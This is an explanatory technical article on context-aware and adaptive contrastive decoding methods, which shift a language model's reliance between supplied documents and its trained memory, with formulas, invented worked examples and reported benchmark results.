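# Context-aware and contrastive decoding: shifting a language model between its context and its memory

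## Two sources of knowledge and how a model picks its next word

Context-aware decoding belongs to a family of methods that change how strongly a language model relies on the text it is given, relative to what it learned in training. The methods work at inference time, while the model is generating text, without changing its weights. They compare two sets of probabilities for the next word and enlarge the difference between them, so researchers group most of them under the broader term contrastive decoding. They are used mainly for summarisation and for question answering over retrieved documents, where a fluent model can contradict the document it was given.

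### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one; "unicorn", for instance, may consist of "unic" and "orn". At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here z(y) is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Most formulas for contrast use log-probabilities, and log p(y) is z(y) minus a quantity that is the same for every token. The difference between two tokens is therefore the same in logits as in log-probabilities, and papers use the two interchangeably.

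A decoding method picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after excluding the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. In open-ended writing, greedy and beam search produce dull and repetitive text, as Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) note in *Contrastive Decoding*, while sampling tends to wander off topic because the effects of poor draws build up. Greedy decoding is the usual choice for short factual answers.

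The model then adds the chosen token to its input and repeats the process until it picks a special token that marks the end of the text. An early token therefore constrains the rest of the answer. The end token has a probability like any other token, so a method that changes the probabilities can unintentionally make answers longer or shorter.

### Context, memory and conflict

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), starts from the observation that a model has two sources of knowledge. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. The context is the text that comes with the question, such as a retrieved passage or an article to summarise. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two support different answers.

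Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA, a model that Meta released in 2023, a document stating that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Much of LLaMA's training data predates the 2022 win, and when they asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two".

A model can also make the opposite error and follow a wrong context when its memory is right. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, asked four open-weight models for the capital of France. Without any context, all four answered "Paris". Given a misleading passage that named Lyon, all four answered "Lyon" under greedy decoding. The same happened with the largest ocean (Pacific became Atlantic) and the painter of the Mona Lisa (Leonardo became Raphael). Jiang and colleagues therefore sort cases by which source is right. In correction cases, memory is wrong and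 the context is right, as with Argentina; in resistance cases, memory is right and the context is wrong, as with Lyon; in agreement cases, both are right. They set aside cases where both are wrong, because mixing two wrong answers can't be expected to yield a correct one.

Whether an unmodified model follows its context or its memory depends partly on how firmly it holds the fact in memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), the odds that a model followed a conflicting context fell by 31 to 40 per cent for each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity. The Llama model in that study followed the context 85 per cent of the time on the facts it held least firmly and 54 per cent on those it held most firmly. These figures come from set-ups that put the two sources in direct competition, for instance by having the model commit to its own answer before it sees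 the contrary text, and they may not carry over to a plain question with one passage attached. The apparent authority of the source also matters. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) gives the example of a colour question where memory supports green and the context gives purple, and the model's response varies with how authoritative the framing is.

A decoder cannot look up which source a given token came from, so contrastive methods compare two runs of the same model. At every step, they run it on the same partial answer, once with the context and question and once with the question alone. The first run gives the with-context distribution, and the second gives the no-context distribution, which stands for parametric knowledge. Ordinary decoding uses only the first. Both the document and the model's weights shape the with-context distribution, which is where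 LLaMA's "Two" came from. The difference between the two distributions shows the document's effect. If the document changes nothing, the distributions are identical and there is no difference to amplify.

The extra run requires more computation. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, so it can't be used through commercial interfaces that return only text, a limitation Jiang and colleagues note for their own method.

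### Scoring a token by a difference

The general idea is to score a token by how much more likely it is under one distribution than under another. Let A be the distribution to strengthen and B the one to move away from. The contrast of a token y is log pA(y) − log pB(y), the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities. A token that is about equally likely under both has a contrast near zero, even if both probabilities are high.

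Dialogue research used this before large language models existed. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, were dealing with chatbots that replied "I don't know" to nearly everything. Their baseline model, which had learned from 20 million pairs of film subtitles, ranked that reply to "what is your name" above "My name is Robert". A stock phrase is a fairly likely reply to any message at all, so they scored a reply T to a message S by

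log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

and thereby penalised replies that are likely whatever the message. With λ = 1 this is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, a measure of how far each makes the other more probable. On Twitter conversations the share of distinct word pairs in the output rose from 0.107 to 0.175, and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 4.86. There was a side effect, and it recurs throughout this literature. The subtracted term penalises good grammar along with cliché, because grammatical sentences are also likely whatever the message. The remedy in 2015 was to apply the penalty only to the first few words of the reply.

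*Coherence boosting* (2021) made the comparison within a single model, contrasting its predictions from a long context with those from a short one. In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and has to repeat her name a few lines later. Given the whole conversation, the model ranked "Alex" first at 1.9 per cent and "Natasha" second at 1.7 per cent. Given only the last few words, it ranked "Natasha" 3,358th at 0.0042 per cent. The full conversation thus made the name about 400 times as likely, and after boosting it ranked first at 20.5 per cent. The paper suggests that models underuse long contexts because training rewards predictions from contexts of every length equally, and long contexts that change the prediction are rare. Larger models needed less correction. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, the best weight on the short context was −0.6 for the smallest GPT-2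 and −0.2 for the largest GPT-3.

Their Natasha example has the form that CAD later took over:

log pA(y) + α [log pA(y) − log pB(y)]

α is the contrast strength. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary decoding from A, and the Natasha example uses 0.5. With greedy decoding, the dialogue formula chooses the same next word if λ = α / (1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5, and λ approaches 1 as α goes to infinity.

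The distributions can come from different models. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered GPT-2 away from abusive language by adding to its logits the difference between those of two other models, an "expert" fine-tuned on inoffensive comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52 to 13 per cent, but perplexity, which is lower for more natural text, rose from about 25 to 32.

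Researchers in image generation developed the same formula separately. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to remove noise from pictures both with a label, such as a breed of dog, and without it. To generate a picture, they took (1 + w) times the labelled estimate minus w times the unlabelled one. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) describes the usual scale, which corresponds to 1 + w. A value of 0 removes the condition's influence, 1 keeps it as learned, and values above 1 amplify the difference between the two estimates, which can improve fidelity to the condition while reducing variety. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied the technique to text, with the prompt in place of the label.

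By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(y | c) / p(y) is proportional to p(c | y), the probability of the condition given the output. Contrasting the probabilities with and without the document therefore treats the generative model as a classifier that can guess the document from the word. Ho and Salimans warn that a classifier derived this way is not guaranteed to be good when the underlying model is imperfect, as all language models are.

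### Absurd tokens and the plausibility constraint

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li and colleagues subtracted the log-probabilities of a small model, the amateur, from those of a large one, the expert. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so text to which the expert gives a much higher probability than the amateur does should be free of those faults. The main pairs were OPT-13B with OPT-125M and GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small. Human judges rated the resulting text more coherent than text from nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as they rated it less coherent. The paper also gives the clearest account of what goes wrong with subtraction.

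They used the bare difference, without the leading log pA(y) term, which fails in two ways. First, it can score implausible tokens too high. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, where the right continuation was "1961", the expert gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but the first is tens of thousands of times larger, so "NetMessage" got the highest contrast, 10.6. Second, it can score easy tokens too low. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability near 0.99, so its contrast is only 0.0006, lower than that of bad continuations.

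The plausibility constraint deals with both. It admits a token only if

pA(y) ≥ β × (the highest probability that A gives to any token)

and contrast then ranks the tokens that remain. Li and colleagues set β to 0.1. (They write it α, which is easy to confuse with the contrast strength.) If the expert's favourite has a probability of 0.6, a rival needs at least 0.06, which disposes of "NetMessage". If the favourite has 0.99, the bar stands at 0.099 while all other tokens together share 0.01, so "orn" is the only candidate and wins whatever its contrast. The cut-off thus tightens when the expert is sure and loosens when it is not.

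The constraint proved essential. Without it, the score on MAUVE, which compares the distributions of generated and human text on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. DExperts already had a simpler version, which allowed only tokens from the base model's top-k or nucleus set, and *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds the cut-off to classifier-free guidance for the same reason. CAD's formula has no such rule, but its log pA(y) term gives some protection, which weakens as the strength increases. At a strength of 1, "NetMessage" would score about −9, while "1961", to which the expert gave a probability of 0.1, starts from −2.3 before any contrast. A plausibility constraint filters out only tokens the model finds unlikely, so "Lyon" passes it easily.

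Li and colleagues also found that contrasting a large model with a small one does not always help. In summarisation, using a small summariser as the amateur gave worse results than using no contrast, because the outputs it preferred were already good. Subtracting distribution B helps when the fault one wants to remove is concentrated in B.

### Four positions

When the model's memory is out of date, the obvious thing to subtract is the same model's prediction without the document. Shi and colleagues do this at a fixed strength, which amplifies the context at every token. Other methods, including *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026), amplify the context in proportion to its conflict with the model's memory and make no adjustment where there is no conflict. Jiang and colleagues, and in a different way *No-Worse Context-Aware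 Decoding* (2026), have the decoder choose at each token whether to follow the context or the memory. *DoLa*, by Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), needs no second source. It amplifies what forms in the network's later layers, where "Olympia" gains on "Seattle" as the capital of Washington State.

The disagreement is partly about trust, including whether a decoder can assume the context is right and whether it should suppress the model's memory or sharpen it. It is also about measurement, including whether the same strength works for documents that correct the model and documents that repeat what it knows. Probabilities measure how strongly a model favors a word, but it is an open question whether they can show which source is correct.

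## Context-aware decoding: amplifying what the context adds

Shi and colleagues based CAD on a hypothesis about why LLaMA answered "Two" when given a document listing three World Cup victories. They hypothesized that when a document is unfamiliar to a model or contradicts what it learned in training, the model relies too much on memory and too little on the document. The document still makes "Three" more likely than it would be otherwise, but not the most likely answer. CAD amplifies this increase.

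*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) provides later evidence for the hypothesis. The researchers gave models a list of statements about a famous person and asked for a biography that included all of them and added nothing. They scored the results with F1, which falls when a text omits listed statements or adds others. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 83.5 out of 100. When the researchers swapped in another famous person's name, so that Oscar Wilde, for example, was said to have discovered quantum mechanics, its score fell to 23.7, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.0 to 74.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 93.1 to 1.0, but He and colleagues attribute this to refusals to write false statements, so a low score does not always mean that a model overlooked the text. The hypothesis also has clear exceptions, such as the four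 models that named Lyon as the capital of France after a single misleading passage.

### The formula

Let c be the context, x the query and y a candidate for the next token. Both runs of the model also see the partial answer, which the formulas below leave out for brevity. CAD takes the with-context probability of each token and multiplies it by a correction:

p_CAD(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

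The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The values on the right do not sum to 1, so the decoder divides each of them by their total. The ratio in brackets measures how much the context changed the token's probability. A ratio of 2 means that the context doubled the probability, and a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the context, which the dialogue researchers used in 2015.

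Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log p_CAD(y) = (1 + α) log p(y | c, x) − α log p(y | x) + constant

Logits can stand in for the log-probabilities here, which gives the form in which Shi and colleagues state the method:

p_CAD = softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | c, x) − α · logit(y | x)]

The decoder can pick a token from the resulting distribution in any of the usual ways. Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding for short answers and nucleus sampling for summaries.

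### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model has just read the question about Argentina, and its probabilities for the next token are those in the second and third columns of the table.

| Next token | Without context | With context | Ratio | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| "Three" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
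| Other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Ordinary greedy decoding uses the with-context column and answers "Two". CAD at α = 1 multiplies each with-context probability by its ratio, which gives 0.36 for "Two", 0.80 for "Three" and 0.10 for the rest. Dividing these by their total, 1.26, gives the last column. At α = 0.5, CAD multiplies by the square root of the ratio instead. "Three" has the highest probability at both values of α.

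The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Without the document, the model favours "Two" over "Three" by 3.5 to 1. The document shifts the odds towards "Three" by a factor of 2.8 (2.00 divided by 0.71). Applying this factor once gives the with-context odds, which still favour "Two" by 1.25 to 1. Applying it twice gives the odds under CAD at α = 1, which favour "Three" by 2.24 to 1. In general, CAD applies the factor 1 + α times, so the two tokens are equally likely when 2.8 to the power 1 + α equals 3.5, at α ≈ 0.22.

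Xu (2023) repeated and extended the original summarisation experiments in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, and describes the two distributions as a prior and a posterior, the model's predictions before and after it receives the context. In these terms, CAD keeps the prior at full weight and counts the document's evidence 1 + α times, although Shi and colleagues say that it factors out the prior. At α = 1, one document counts as much as two independent sources reporting the same thing. This correction is reasonable if the model gives documents about half the weight they deserve, but too strong if it already weighs them properly.

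Jiang and colleagues describe the effect as a trade-off between two distances. They measure distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. CAD's output is the distribution q that minimises

KL(q ‖ with-context) − η · KL(q ‖ no-context), where η = α / (1 + α)

The first term keeps the output close to the with-context distribution, and the second rewards distance from the no-context distribution. The weight η is one third at α = 0.5 and one half at α = 1. As α increases, η approaches 1 and the odds between two tokens can change without limit.

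They also give a general formula for the crossing point. On their scale, where the mixing exponent τ equals 1 + α, the Argentina example crosses at about 1.22. In their analysis of correction cases, they assume that the with-context distribution already favours the right token. The crossing is then below 1, and greedy decoding picks the right token without any contrast. CAD can correct a greedy answer only when the document has improved the right token's odds against the leading token without putting it first. If the document had left the odds between "Two" and "Three" unchanged, CAD would not have produced "Three" at any strength.

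### What counts as the context

CAD requires choosing which part of the prompt to leave out of the second run. Shi and colleagues divided the prompts for their main tasks as follows.

| Task | Context (first run only) | Query (both runs) |
|---|---|---|
| XSUM, one-sentence news summaries | The article | "Summarize the article in one sentence. Summary:" |
| NQ-Swap, questions on altered documents | A passage placing Elon Musk in charge of Twitter | "Who is Twitter CEO now?" |
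| MemoTrap, proverbs with a changed ending | "Write a quote that ends in the word 'early':" | "Better late than" |

NQ-Swap most closely fits the description of a knowledge conflict. Each question's original answer is a named person, place or organisation, and that name is replaced with a random one in the document that supports the answer. A model that follows the document should give the replacement.

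In MemoTrap, the context is an instruction rather than a document. The second run receives only "Better late than", for which the model's memory strongly favours "never". Subtracting that run's scores lowers "never" relative to "early". In Shi and colleagues' example, ordinary decoding produced "never" and CAD produced "early". The formula works the same way for instructions and documents because "context" is whatever text the user leaves out of the second run.

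With summaries, it is less clear what the second run represents. A model asked to summarise an article it hasn't been given has no particular fact to recall, so its distribution reflects what news summaries are generally like. CAD then favours words that depend on the actual article over words that would suit any article. One article reported the death of the Irish actor Lally. The ordinary summary called him a Westminster actor and gave his age as 82, and Shi and colleagues note that it contained text the article does not mention. The CAD summary mentioned only his death in hospital and the two television series that had made him known.

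Because both runs are given the partial answer, CAD has the most effect at the first word where possible answers differ. Once the decoder has written "Elon", "Musk" is almost certain with or without the passage, so its ratio is close to 1 and CAD changes little. If the decoder has started on the wrong name, the passage can do little to change the rest of it.

Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, reasoning that memory needs more correction when it contradicts the context. With these settings, CAD outperformed ordinary decoding on all these tasks. Xu set α to 0.3 for his main runs, and He and colleagues set it to 0.9 when they used CAD as a baseline.

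### Assumptions about the context and the memory

CAD assumes that the context is trustworthy. If the page in the worked example were a hoax and Argentina had won only twice, the same probabilities would still produce "Three" at a strength of 0.22, replacing a correct answer with a false one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this condition when they write of overriding prior knowledge with "reliable and trusted information", but the formula does not check whether it holds. He and colleagues make the same assumption for their own task, where the text a user supplies should always override the model's memory. Their examples are the latest research on COVID-19 and a patient's list of approved treatments, where an outdated memory could do harm. They also call this position "an extreme stance" that may not suit every use.

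*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) gives a general argument against fixed rules of this kind. Suppose a share π of contexts is reliable, and a rule gets a proportion a of answers right when the context is reliable and b when it is not. Its overall score is πa + (1 − π)b, a straight line in π. The best attainable score at each π is the highest of many such lines, so it forms a convex curve, which bends upwards. A straight line can touch that curve at one point or along one straight stretch, and lies below it everywhere else. CAD at a fixed strength is one such rule, so it may be the best choice for a library of vetted documents and a poor one for open web search, where more of the passages are wrong.

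The method also assumes that the no-context distribution fairly represents what the model remembers. Most of Xu's prompts for questions about a document keep the whole template and leave the document slot empty, so the model has to answer "according to the Document" when there is none. A model tuned for conversation might well begin by pointing out that the document is missing, and CAD would then subtract the scores for that remark instead of those for a remembered answer.

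Even a plain question is an imperfect test of a model's memory. To establish what a model knew, Jiang and colleagues asked for each fact in three wordings, using both greedy decoding and repeated sampling. They counted a fact as known if the model got all three wordings right and as wrong if it missed all three, and they excluded the rest as uncertain. CAD relies on a single wording and treats a confident memory the same as a guess.

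Shi and colleagues say in a footnote that CAD is harmless when the context is irrelevant to the answer, because the distributions with and without the context are then equal and there is nothing to amplify at any value of α. This holds only if the two distributions are identical, and an irrelevant passage will usually still shift the probabilities a little, for instance by making its own names and phrases more likely. CAD amplifies this shift too. At α = 1 it doubles the change in the log-odds between any two tokens, which does no harm when one answer is far ahead but can determine which is chosen when two are nearly level.

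CAD also acts on the token that ends the text. Jiang and colleagues show that it enlarges any shift towards stopping or continuing, so an answer may break off early or run on.

### Computing cost and access to logits

He and colleagues give the usual estimate of CAD's cost: it takes two forward passes (runs of the input through the network) and is therefore twice as expensive as ordinary decoding. Xu counted the operations and arrived at a lower figure for long contexts. Each token that passes through a model with N parameters takes roughly 2N operations, so the total depends on the number of tokens. Writing |c|, |x| and |y| for the lengths of context, query and answer, the counts are

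- ordinary decoding: |c| + |x| + |y|
- CAD: |c| + 2|x| + 2|y|

The context appears only once in the second line because the second run leaves it out. The extra work as a share of the original is therefore (|x| + |y|) / (|c| + |x| + |y|). For an 800-token article with a 10-token instruction and a 70-token summary, ordinary decoding processes 880 tokens and CAD processes 960, an increase of 9 per cent. For a 50-token passage with a 15-token question and a 200-token answer, the totals are 265 and 480, an increase of 81 per cent. Saying that CAD doubles the computation is therefore fair when the context is short, but far too high when it is long. Xu's count omits the part of the computation per token that grows with input length. Including it would lower the estimated increase further, since the second run has a shorter input.

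Running time is closer to the usual estimate. When Xu summarised news articles on a single Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, ordinary decoding took 0.042 seconds per token and CAD took 0.077, or 83 per cent more. The likely explanation is that reading a prompt and writing an answer load the hardware differently. Models normally store their intermediate results for text they have already processed in a key-value cache, so they process the prompt once and then take one further step for each new token, as *MAPLE* (2025) explains in an analysis of very long prompts. The model can read the prompt's tokens in parallel, but it has to write the answer one token at a time, and each step involves loading all of its weights, however short the input. CAD takes two such steps per token. It hardly increases the total arithmetic, because most of that goes into reading the long document, but it nearly doubles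 the waiting time, because much of that goes into writing. Xu ran the two passes one after the other, but mentions that they could be combined in a single batch, which would use more of the card's memory.

CAD needs logits, or at least probabilities, from both runs, so it can't be used with many commercial models. Shi and colleagues named ChatGPT and GPT-4 as possible examples. An interface that returns only the few most probable tokens is of little help. CAD gives the largest boost to tokens that are unlikely in the run without the context, and these are the most likely to be missing from that run's list. The user also has to feed each chosen token back into both runs before the next step, which isn't possible if the interface returns only complete answers.

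## Adaptive contrast: amplifying only as much as the sources disagree

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found in *ADACAD* that CAD at α = 1 reorders a model's most probable tokens about as much when a document agrees with the model's memory as when it conflicts with it. Shi and colleagues had expected a fixed contrast strength to do no harm in a similar case, when a document adds nothing, because there would be no difference to amplify. To test documents that agree, Wang, Prasad and colleagues had Llama 3 70B answer 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and replaced the reference answer in each passage with the model's own. The passages in this set, NQ-Synth, therefore never contradict the model. The researchers measured how far CAD reordered the 20 most probable tokens with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same. The correlation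 was 0.57 on NQ-Synth and 0.56 on NQ-Swap, whose altered passages conflict with the model's memory.

With real questions, the context sometimes contradicts the model's memory and sometimes agrees with it. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model whose training data ends in September 2022 is asked how many times France has hosted the Summer Olympics. A page from after July 2024 gives three, which contradicts the model's memory, while an older page gives two, which agrees with it. In their illustration, CAD at α = 1 corrects the model's answer with the newer page but makes it wrong with the older one.

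No single α works for both the Argentina example and the following variation on it. With the page listing three World Cup victories, CAD needed an α above 0.22 to answer "Three". Suppose the page instead dates from before 2022 and says that Argentina has won twice and lost three finals. Without the page, the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.80 and "Three" 0.10. With the page, "Two" still leads, but the mention of three lost finals helps raise "Three", and the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45 (again, invented numbers). Any α above about 0.05 then puts "Three" ahead, contradicting the page.

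### COIECD: choosing between two scoring rules

COIECD, the earliest of the adaptive methods here, sorts tokens into two groups and scores each group differently. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on the observation that natural text tends to stay within a narrow band of entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. It equals the average information content of the distribution's tokens, where a token's information content is minus the logarithm of its probability. A context that agrees with the model's memory should look like text the model could have written, so a token outside the band may signal a conflict.

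The test compares two quantities:

- I(y) = −log p(y | c, x), the token's information content with the context
- H = the entropy of the no-context distribution

A token counts as non-conflicting if I(y) − H stays within bounds. To set the bounds, Yuan and colleagues pass the differences through a softmax, which gives each token a value δ(y), and they define the non-conflicting set C as the tokens for which

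(1/λ) · min δ ≤ δ(y) ≤ λ · max δ, with λ = 0.25

If only one token falls below the lower bound, they set that bound to 0, on the reasoning that a single outlier reflects confidence. (The main text of Jiang and colleagues calls C the set of conflict tokens, which reverses the original definition.)

With g(y) = log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | x) for the contrast, the scores are

- tokens in C: log p(y | x) + α · g(y)
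- all other tokens: log p(y | c, x) + α · g(y)

Yuan and colleagues start the score for non-conflicting tokens from the no-context distribution because they want these tokens to rely more on the model's memory. At α = 1, the value they use throughout, the memory terms cancel and the score becomes log p(y | c, x), which is ordinary decoding. The score for the other tokens becomes 2 log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | x), which is CAD at α = 1, so COIECD applies CAD only to those tokens.

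H drops out of the test because it is the same for every candidate token, and adding a constant does not change a softmax. As printed, δ(y) is proportional to 1 / p(y | c, x), and the lower bound picks out tokens with more than a quarter of the leading token's probability. If the leader has 0.60, CAD's rule applies to every token above 0.15. If the leader has no rival above that line, it counts as non-conflicting and keeps its ordinary score. (The upper bound concerns tokens close to the least likely one in the vocabulary.) The test does not use the no-context distribution. It detects when the model is uncertain between candidates given the document, so it misses cases where the model confidently repeats an outdated fact.

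Yuan and colleagues' ablation fits this reading. With Llama 2 13B and nucleus sampling on Natural Questions, ordinary decoding got 43.8 per cent of answers exactly right and COIECD got 46.2 per cent. Removing the upper bound barely changed COIECD's score, to 46.1, but removing the lower bound reduced it to 44.1, close to that of ordinary decoding.

### ConfCD: strength from confidence

Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, make α itself variable. They also change what the decoder subtracts. Their method, which later papers call ConfCD, runs the model three times: with the question alone, with a relevant passage and with an irrelevant one. Writing z, z⁺ and z⁻ for the three sets of logits, the next token comes from

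softmax[z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)]

In their illustration, memory favours "Taipei" and the relevant passage supports "Nanjing". With the irrelevant passage, "Taipei" is still the more likely answer, so subtracting that passage's logits makes "Taipei" less likely. The subtraction also removes part of the shift that any passage would cause, a shift that CAD would amplify.

The strength depends on how confident the model is, measured by the highest probability it gives to any token. Let C be this maximum without context and C_R the maximum with the relevant passage. Then

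- α = 1 − C, if C is greater than C_R
- α = C_R, otherwise

The adjustment is therefore small when the model is confident from memory and large when it is confident after reading the passage. However, α can jump abruptly. If C is 0.90 and C_R rises from 0.89 to 0.91, α goes from 0.10 to 0.91. The rule also ignores which tokens the two maxima belong to, so the contrast can be strong even when memory and passage favour the same answer.

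ConfCD starts from the no-context logits, whereas CAD starts from the with-context ones, so the same α has a different effect in each. If the irrelevant passage has no effect, z⁻ equals z, and ConfCD mixes memory and context in the proportions 1 − α and α. Since α never exceeds 1, the result can't go past the with-context distribution. In the original Argentina example, C is 0.70 and C_R is 0.50, which gives α = 0.30. ConfCD would still favour "Two" by about 2.6 to 1, while CAD with the same α would produce "Three". Wang and colleagues describe their ConfCD baseline only by its rule for α and mention no irrelevant passage, so their scores may not apply to the three-run method.

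Varying α did not always help. With Llama 2 70B, Zhao and colleagues' variable α scored higher than a fixed α of 1 on TriviaQA (81.7 against 78.4 per cent) but lower on Natural Questions (55.2 against 58.9 per cent).

### AdaCAD: strength from divergence

Wang and colleagues keep CAD's formula and replace α with a measurement of how far the two distributions differ at each step. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the no-context distribution, Q the with-context distribution and M their average. Then

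α = JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Measured in bits, this divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no token in common, so AdaCAD lies between ordinary decoding and CAD at α = 1. It needs no validation data to set the strength and no extra run of the model, because CAD already computes both distributions. AdaCAD changes the ranking more when the sources conflict. Its rank correlation with ordinary decoding was 0.94 on NQ-Synth and 0.86 on NQ-Swap.

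In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a moderate contrast strength succeeds where both extremes fail. Asked how many steps the CN Tower has, Llama 3 70B answered 1,776 from memory, which is the number of steps to the main deck. When the model was given a Wikipedia passage as context, ordinary decoding produced the same answer, and CAD produced a sentence about a man who had climbed the stairs in under eight minutes. AdaCAD gave the reference answer, 2,579.

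In the original Argentina example, M gives 0.60 to "Two", 0.30 to "Three" and 0.10 to everything else. The two KL divergences from M are 0.039 and 0.034 bits. Their average is about 0.04, far below the 0.22 needed for "Three" to overtake "Two". AdaCAD cuts the odds in favour of "Two" from 1.25 to about 1.20, so the answer remains "Two".

The table shows this result alongside three other invented cases. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of "Two" and "Three", and the remaining probability goes to a single other token.

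| Page supplied | Without page | With page | AdaCAD's α | α that gives the page's answer | AdaCAD's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New page: three wins | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.04 | above 0.22 | "Two", wrong |
| New page, with a firmer memory but a larger effect | 0.95 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.22 | above 0.01 | "Three", right |
| Old page: two wins, with a hazy memory | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.95 / 0.03 | 0.28 | any | "Two", right |
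| Old page: two wins, three lost finals | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.12 | below 0.05 | "Three", wrong |

The divergence measures how far the page moved the model's prediction, not how far the page contradicts the model's memory. A page that confirms an uncertain memory can move the prediction a long way, and the largest α in the table comes from a case with no conflict. The prediction hardly moves when a page contradicts the memory but has little effect on the model. If the page has no effect, the distributions with and without it are identical and the divergence is zero, as it can be when the page agrees with the memory.

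The less weight a model gives a document, the less AdaCAD amplifies it, so AdaCAD under-corrects the failure that CAD was meant to fix. It works best when the document has already moved the prediction most of the way and a small adjustment is enough.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they recorded the highest α that AdaCAD reached in each answer. The average was 0.45 on NQ-Swap, less than half of CAD's usual setting, even though every passage in that set conflicts with the original answer. It was 0.28 on NQ-Synth, where no passage conflicts with the model's own answer. The signal separates the two sets, but not widely. On swapped facts, AdaCAD's accuracy falls between that of ordinary decoding and that of CAD.

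In longer texts the divergence starts low, which Wang and colleagues attribute to generic opening words that fit any document. They therefore add a floor for summaries:

α = max(JSD, 0.3)

Wang and colleagues chose 0.3 to match the highest divergences they had seen in question answering without conflict. When the divergence is below 0.3, AdaCAD is the same as CAD at a fixed 0.3, so summaries always get some contrast. This floor would have turned "Two" into "Three" in the original example, but they do not use it for short answers. It also would not help with the old page that mentions three lost finals, where even AdaCAD's 0.12 is too strong.

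### CoCoA: combining several signals

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, object that the Jensen-Shannon divergence treats every shift alike, whether it comes from useful evidence or from noise, and misses subtle conflicts early in a text. They also count the floor of 0.3 as one more setting that somebody has to choose. Their method combines three signals:

- **Rényi divergence**, a family of measures with an adjustable order. At the order they use, 0.5, it is D = −2 log Σ √(P(y) Q(y)). Orders below 1 give more influence to unlikely tokens.
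- **Entropy gap**, ΔH = H(P) − H(Q), which is positive when the context has made the model more certain.
- **Peakedness**, m, the gap between the two highest probabilities in the with-context distribution.

A conflict score s joins D and ΔH through the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1: s = σ(D + ΔH), leaving out a tiny constant. A weight λ then combines s with the peakedness:

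λ = σ(5 log m + log((1 − s) / s))

The output is proportional to P(y)^(1−λ) · Q(y)^λ. Khandelwal and colleagues say that high conflict and a confident context push λ towards 1. But the printed formula lowers λ as conflict rises, because (1 − s) / s falls as s rises. This may be a misprint.

Correcting the sign would still leave a larger problem. Because λ lies between 0 and 1, the output is always a mixture of the two distributions. On Jiang and colleagues' scale, where τ is 0 for memory alone and 1 for the with-context distribution, the original Argentina example needs a τ of 1.22 to change the answer from "Two". No value of λ can achieve this, so the published formula leaves the answer unchanged regardless of its signals' values.

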